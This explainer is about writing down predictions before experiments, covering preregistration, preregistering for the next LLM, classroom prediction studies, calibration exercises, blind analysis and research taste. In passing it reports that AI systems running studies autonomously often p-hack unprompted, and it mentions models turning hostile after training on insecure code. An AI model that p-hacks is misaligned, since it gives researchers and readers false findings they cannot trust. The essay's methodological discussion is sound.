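The hardest objection to answer is that Ines could try her 50 versions in private and then register the one that worked. Under the template, she should disclose the other 49, but she could lie or forget how many there were. Saving every prompt and answer automatically would at least guard against forgetting.

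Some AI researchers already keep their predictions in version control, software that stores successive snapshots of a project's files. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, lists each prediction with the snapshot that contained it before the result came in. Of 28 scored predictions, 19 came true. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), on how models learn and lose rules during training, has a separate category for predictions that could not be scored because they failed a validity check, and never reclassifies them as "passed" or "failed". But people can alter the dates in their own version history, so outsiders can be sure that a prediction came before its result only if someone else holds a copy.

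### Registering before the model exists

Ordinary preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, but researchers can test a language model as soon as it is released, before they register anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their experiment on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the real test on the first eligible model to come out. However many versions they try before registering, they can't have tried any of them on the model used for the real test.

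The researchers checked the idea with two tasks where the right answer was no effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' food had fewer calories. When one of 11 set-ups produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in about 73% of cases. The researchers then registered the experiment themselves in March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the next.

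Much of the 73% for the food task could be chance. A set-up counted as producing a false finding if the model chose the second day for at least 53% of about 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would reach that level 31% of the time, and would miss it on a second try 69% of the time. The protocol would still have stopped those false findings, but any repeat of the experiment might have done the same. The peer reviews are better evidence, because a model that judged them correctly would never say "AI".

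Thomas and colleagues also cite research showing that AI systems that run whole studies on their own often p-hack without being told to. Such a system could follow the same protocol, but it would have to wait for a new model. The protocol can't help when the question is about one particular model, such as whether GPT-4o becomes hostile after training on insecure code, because a different result on the next model wouldn't show that the first result was false.

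## What the practice improves and what it costs

Writing down predictions might help a researcher notice surprises she would otherwise miss, learn more from each result, and become a better forecaster. Experiments fairly directly support the benefit for noticing surprises. They also support the benefit for learning, but only for students learning facts that their teachers or the experimenters already knew. The evidence for better forecasting is mostly testimony from people who keep prediction logs.

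### Noticing the surprise

*When generating a prediction boosts learning* (Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge, 2018) compared predicting a result before seeing it with deciding afterwards what one would have predicted. In one block, 36 German university students looked at pairs of European flags, said which country had more people, and then saw the populations. In the other block, the same students saw the populations first and then said what they would have expected. A camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

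Students' pupils widened more at unexpected answers than at expected ones when they had predicted first, but responded equally to both when they judged afterwards. The evidence for a difference between the two conditions is weaker than this contrast suggests, with p = 0.037 on a one-sided test and about 0.07 on the more usual two-sided test.

In *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 23 school students questions such as how many out of ten animal species are insects. The students' predictions missed the true number by 2.36 on average. When they saw the number first and then said what they would have predicted, they missed by 1.63. Judging afterwards therefore understated their error by almost a third.

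Both experiments measured students' surprise in the seconds after an answer appeared, and the students didn't have to act on it. A researcher who notices a surprising result can still ignore it and start the next run.

### Learning more from a result

The best-known classroom study took place in a physics course for 133 premedical students at Harvard. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom demonstrations*, used seven demonstrations, such as a race between two balls on tracks with the same start and finish, one of which dips lower in the middle. Each week, some groups of students only watched, some predicted the outcome first, some predicted it and later discussed it with classmates, and some saw nothing. The groups swapped roles from week to week. At the end of the semester, the students had to say what would happen in the same seven situations and explain why:

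| What students had done | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen the demonstration | 61% | 22% | none |
| Watched it | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Crouch and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages that counts as small from 0.2 and medium from 0.5. Compared with seeing nothing, watching had an effect of 0.19 on outcomes and 0.05 on explanations, while predicting and then watching had effects of 0.35 and 0.18.

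They compared each group with the students who had seen nothing, which doesn't establish that predicting beats watching. Based on their figures, students who predicted did better than those who only watched by 7 points on outcomes and 6 points on explanations, but each difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.11 and 0.18). Still, both differences favor predicting, which took only two extra minutes. The students also didn't need to predict well to benefit, since only 26% of the predictions in the third row were right.

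Predicting may help partly because students then observe the demonstration more accurately. Many students alter their memory of a demonstration to fit their ideas about physics, according to *Classroom demonstrations*, a page by the Mazur Group, the laboratory that ran the Harvard study. When physicists at two large universities asked students what they had just seen, about one in five reports contradicted what had happened. Students who had predicted first were roughly 20% more likely to observe the outcome correctly, even if their prediction was wrong.

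Predicting also makes students think about the question, which might help whether they do it before or after seeing the answer. The experiment with flags controls for this, because the students answered the same question in both blocks. Before and after each block, they ranked twelve countries by population. Their average error fell from 2.33 places to 0.90 when they predicted, and from 2.12 to 1.11 when they judged afterwards. The advantage for predicting was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), but half of it comes from the students having started out worse on the countries they would later make predictions about, which gave them more room to improve.

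In a second task, Brod and colleagues had the students predict football scores. Predicting didn't change how many scores they remembered overall, but it helped them remember the unexpected ones. The school students showed the same pattern with trivia. When they judged an answer only after seeing it, they remembered it less well the more it surprised them, but when they predicted first, they remembered very surprising answers about as well as expected ones. This is encouraging for researchers, who most need to remember results that contradict their expectations.

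Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues found in *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* that only children with good inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a first response, learned from outcomes they had predicted incorrectly.

These findings apply only partly to researchers. The students got correct answers within seconds, while an experiment can take weeks and may give a false result because of a bug, in which case remembering the result doesn't help. Researchers can also reread their data, and they usually care about it more than students care about a required course. The ranking task is the most similar to research because the students had to combine scattered comparisons into one picture, but they did it in half an hour with facts from an atlas. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on scientists and their own results.

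### Becoming a better forecaster

Researchers who log their predictions get the feedback that calibration requires, but it is unclear how much they improve. Practice seems to have helped weather forecasters, but not frequent users of the Social Science Prediction Platform.

According to the organiser of a workshop on planning, AI safety researchers practised on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. Players normally experiment as they go, but the researchers had to study a level without moving, write a complete plan and give each step a probability, aiming to solve the level on the first try. If they didn't know how part of the level worked, they wrote down two or three guesses.

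Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption a 70% chance, and made a plan that failed. Each then did the same with a second assumption and a third, again giving them about 70%, though one researcher eventually came down to 60%. If their probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, all nine plans would fail less than once in 30,000 tries.

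They knew the level had a solution, and they could think of only one thing that might work. But they underestimated the chance that the solution was something they hadn't thought of. A researcher who can think of only one explanation for a result can make the same mistake, and she has no guarantee that her problem is solvable.

A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance of success and was still shaken by how unexpected the errors were.

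This anecdote involves a few people and some deliberately tricky puzzles, with no comparison group. It is decent evidence that intelligent people can stay overconfident minutes after being wrong, but not that the exercise reduces their overconfidence. The organiser admits they have no result yet that clearly shows this kind of training helps. They had also become good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over to questions they personally cared about.

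### Training research judgment

Researchers also use predictions to develop research taste, the judgment needed to choose good problems and experiments. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea often takes months, so people get only a few pieces of feedback a year. His exercises replace some of that feedback with a kind that takes less time but is less reliable. In one, a researcher lists her ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, thinks over their disagreements, and discusses any that remain. In another, she watches for other people trying ideas she has had and compares their results with what she expected, which saves her the months of work needed to test the ideas herself.

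Neel Nanda compares research taste to a neural network that needs a lot of training data. He advises students to predict a mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking whether to run experiment A or B. If the mentor disagrees, the student should find out what the mentor knew or considered, and repeat the reasoning back to check their understanding. He also suggests predicting a paper's methods and results before reading them. He expects people to improve fastest at designing single experiments, where feedback can come within hours, and slowest at choosing projects.

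A mentor's opinion is only a substitute for an experimental result. Suppose Tom's mentor picks the better of two experiments 70% of the time. If Tom learns to predict the mentor perfectly, he too will be right 70% of the time, and he will make the same mistakes as the mentor. Christian Szegedy, a researcher whose reply Olah includes, says that most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be asked about it. Tom could record the mentor's forecast next to his own and score both against the experiment's result.

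The evidence for these exercises comes from researchers' personal experience. Olah thinks they helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but says he is hardly an expert. Nanda draws on his experience supervising more than twenty papers. Both have seen many projects succeed and fail, but neither reports comparing people who did these exercises with researchers who trained in some other way.

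### Time, attention and attachment

A physics class could easily spare two minutes per prediction, but the total time depends on the number of experiments. If Tom does twenty short runs a day and spends ten minutes writing a full entry for each, the entries take more than three hours. Writing one line per run, at half a minute each, would take ten minutes.

A prediction may also draw attention away from what it doesn't mention. *Guessing as a learning intervention* (St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn, 2023) combined studies in which people answered questions about a text or lecture before studying it. On average, the questions improved later memory of the material they covered by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.54), but had almost no effect on memory of the rest (g = 0.04). Some studies found that people learned the rest less well, and others found that they learned it better.

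Yanai and Lercher (2020) report a more worrying result in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They gave students invented data on the weight and daily steps of 1,786 people. Some students had to test three hypotheses and say what else they could conclude, while others only had to say what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a waving gorilla. Among the 33 students in this comparison, those without hypotheses had almost five times the odds of finding it (p = 0.034).

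In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues object that finding an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like making a discovery, and compare missing it to a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. Yanai and Lercher reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that the gorilla only showed who had plotted the data, which any scientist exploring a dataset should do. That is a good answer, but it also limits the result. The students could test all three hypotheses without making a plot, so they may have skipped it because they had a list of tasks to finish. They were also testing someone else's hypotheses, and nobody asked them to predict the results. Ines can largely avoid this drawback by always plotting her data, whatever she has predicted.

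Researchers can also become attached to a forecast, especially if they made it in public and now have a position to defend. The evidence for this is anecdotal. Olah describes researchers who start on a problem by circumstance and then can't leave it. He suggests that every year or two they list the most promising alternatives and ask which they would choose if starting again. Nanda often sees beginners cling to flawed ideas, and finds that watching a few exciting ideas fail tends to help. Keeping a private record of failed predictions might therefore reduce attachment. A claim is also easier to give up if the researcher assigned it a 70% probability instead of announcing that it was true.

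### Expectations that affect what people see

Decades ago, Richard Feynman and other physicists noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than they should have been, as the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recall in *Blind analysis* (2015). If two laboratories measure a constant independently, each with a standard error of one unit, their results should differ by more than one unit about 48% of the time. If they differ much less often, either the laboratories are overstating their errors or the earlier result is influencing the later one.

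An expectation can bias results without any dishonesty. Suppose Tom expects a score of 70%. If he gets 62%, he looks for a bug in his script, but if he gets 71%, he records the score and moves on. He will fix bugs that push scores away from 70% and leave in those that push them towards it. Writing the prediction down may strengthen this habit by giving him a target, but he would have had the expectation anyway.

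Scientists in the mid-twentieth century found that experimenters and subjects often unconsciously changed their behaviour to match their expectations. According to *How scientists fool themselves*, a feature in *Nature*, this led to the double-blind standard, in which neither group knows who is getting which treatment. Blind analysis applies the same idea to data. Researchers modify the data so that they can't see their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). By then they should have made every analytical decision and debugged every program, according to a definition Christensen quotes in a post for social scientists.

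Analysis blinding takes at least two people, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who settles on an analysis before seeing the real result. *Flexible Yet Fair* describes this arrangement for psychologists. For Tom's next comparison, Ines could randomly label the original and fine-tuned models A and B. Tom would see that one scored 12 points higher without being told whether it was the fine-tuned one. But if he is confident that fine-tuning helps, he will assume that it was. Ines could instead shuffle the record of which model gave each answer. Tom would then not see the real gap, but he could still decide how to score garbled answers and whether to drop ambiguous questions.

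Researchers doing a blind analysis can respond to problems they find in the disguised data, instead of having to anticipate them in a preregistered plan. MacCoun and Perlmutter add that blind analysis exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can make them more creative and more critical of their methods. But it leaves no record of what Tom expected, so he would still need his log.

### When a prediction is premature

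To write a prediction with a resolution criterion, a researcher has to know what to measure, and early in a project she often doesn't. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that much of interpretability is at this stage. Researchers in established sciences can test one hypothesis against another because they know which ones are plausible. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and no single measurement would have revealed what was missing.

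They give an example from their own work on sparse autoencoders. A change to the training method looked promising on summary statistics, and they had to inspect the features to discover that the statistics were misleading. A prediction that the statistics would improve would have come true without exposing the mistake.

Instead of a statistical test, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex and detailed to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells under his microscope, he had plainly found something, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things without reporting them. Hindsight bias hardly threatens a finding like that, because whether the cells are there doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

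This standard works better for showing that something exists than for showing what it means. Olah and Jermyn warn that some pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on look highly structured mainly because the image itself is structured. They also say it is very easy to fool yourself with qualitative research. A researcher who finds a striking feature can still be wrong about what it does, but she can test her interpretation with a prediction.

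Nanda distinguishes exploring from testing. The aim of exploring is to gain information quickly, and he thinks researchers should usually put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". Beginners often feel stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. Testing starts when a researcher can write down a hypothesis, such as the claim that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends it, and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. At that stage, he wants any case studies to use randomly chosen examples, because people easily pick ones that fit the hypothesis.

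One of Yanai and Lercher's projects alternated between testing an idea and exploring data. The team collected data to see whether tumours progress through known cell states over time, and found little sign that they do. While exploring the same data, they noticed an unusual, poorly described state, and then generated more data to check that it was real. If they had written down a prediction about the progression, they would have had a record that the result fell short of it, but the prediction would not have helped them find the new state. The time to write another prediction was just before they collected the second set of data.

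### A line, a full entry or nothing

A full entry is premature if the researcher can't name two possible results that would lead her to do different things next. If she writes one anyway, she will have to invent a measure, and may then pay too much attention to it. She can still write a rough guess, such as "60% that I find no pattern I can describe". Alex Turner could have written such a guess in less than a minute before he moved the mouse's target.

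Nobody seems to have tested how much detail is worth the effort, but the costs suggest a division like this:

| Experiment | What to write beforehand |
|---|---|
| A check that the code runs | Nothing |
| A first look at unfamiliar data | Nothing, or a rough guess |
| A short run, such as one with a new training setting | One line with a number and a credence |
| A test, on new data, of a pattern found while exploring | A full entry |
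| A run that is expensive, will decide what the project does next, or divides two colleagues | A full entry, with a forecast from each colleague |

If Ines chooses which short runs to predict, she will probably skip the ones that seem obvious, where hindsight bias is hardest to notice. She could let the computer pick one short run in ten at random for a full entry. If a run with only a one-line guess surprises her, she can write a full entry before she repeats it.
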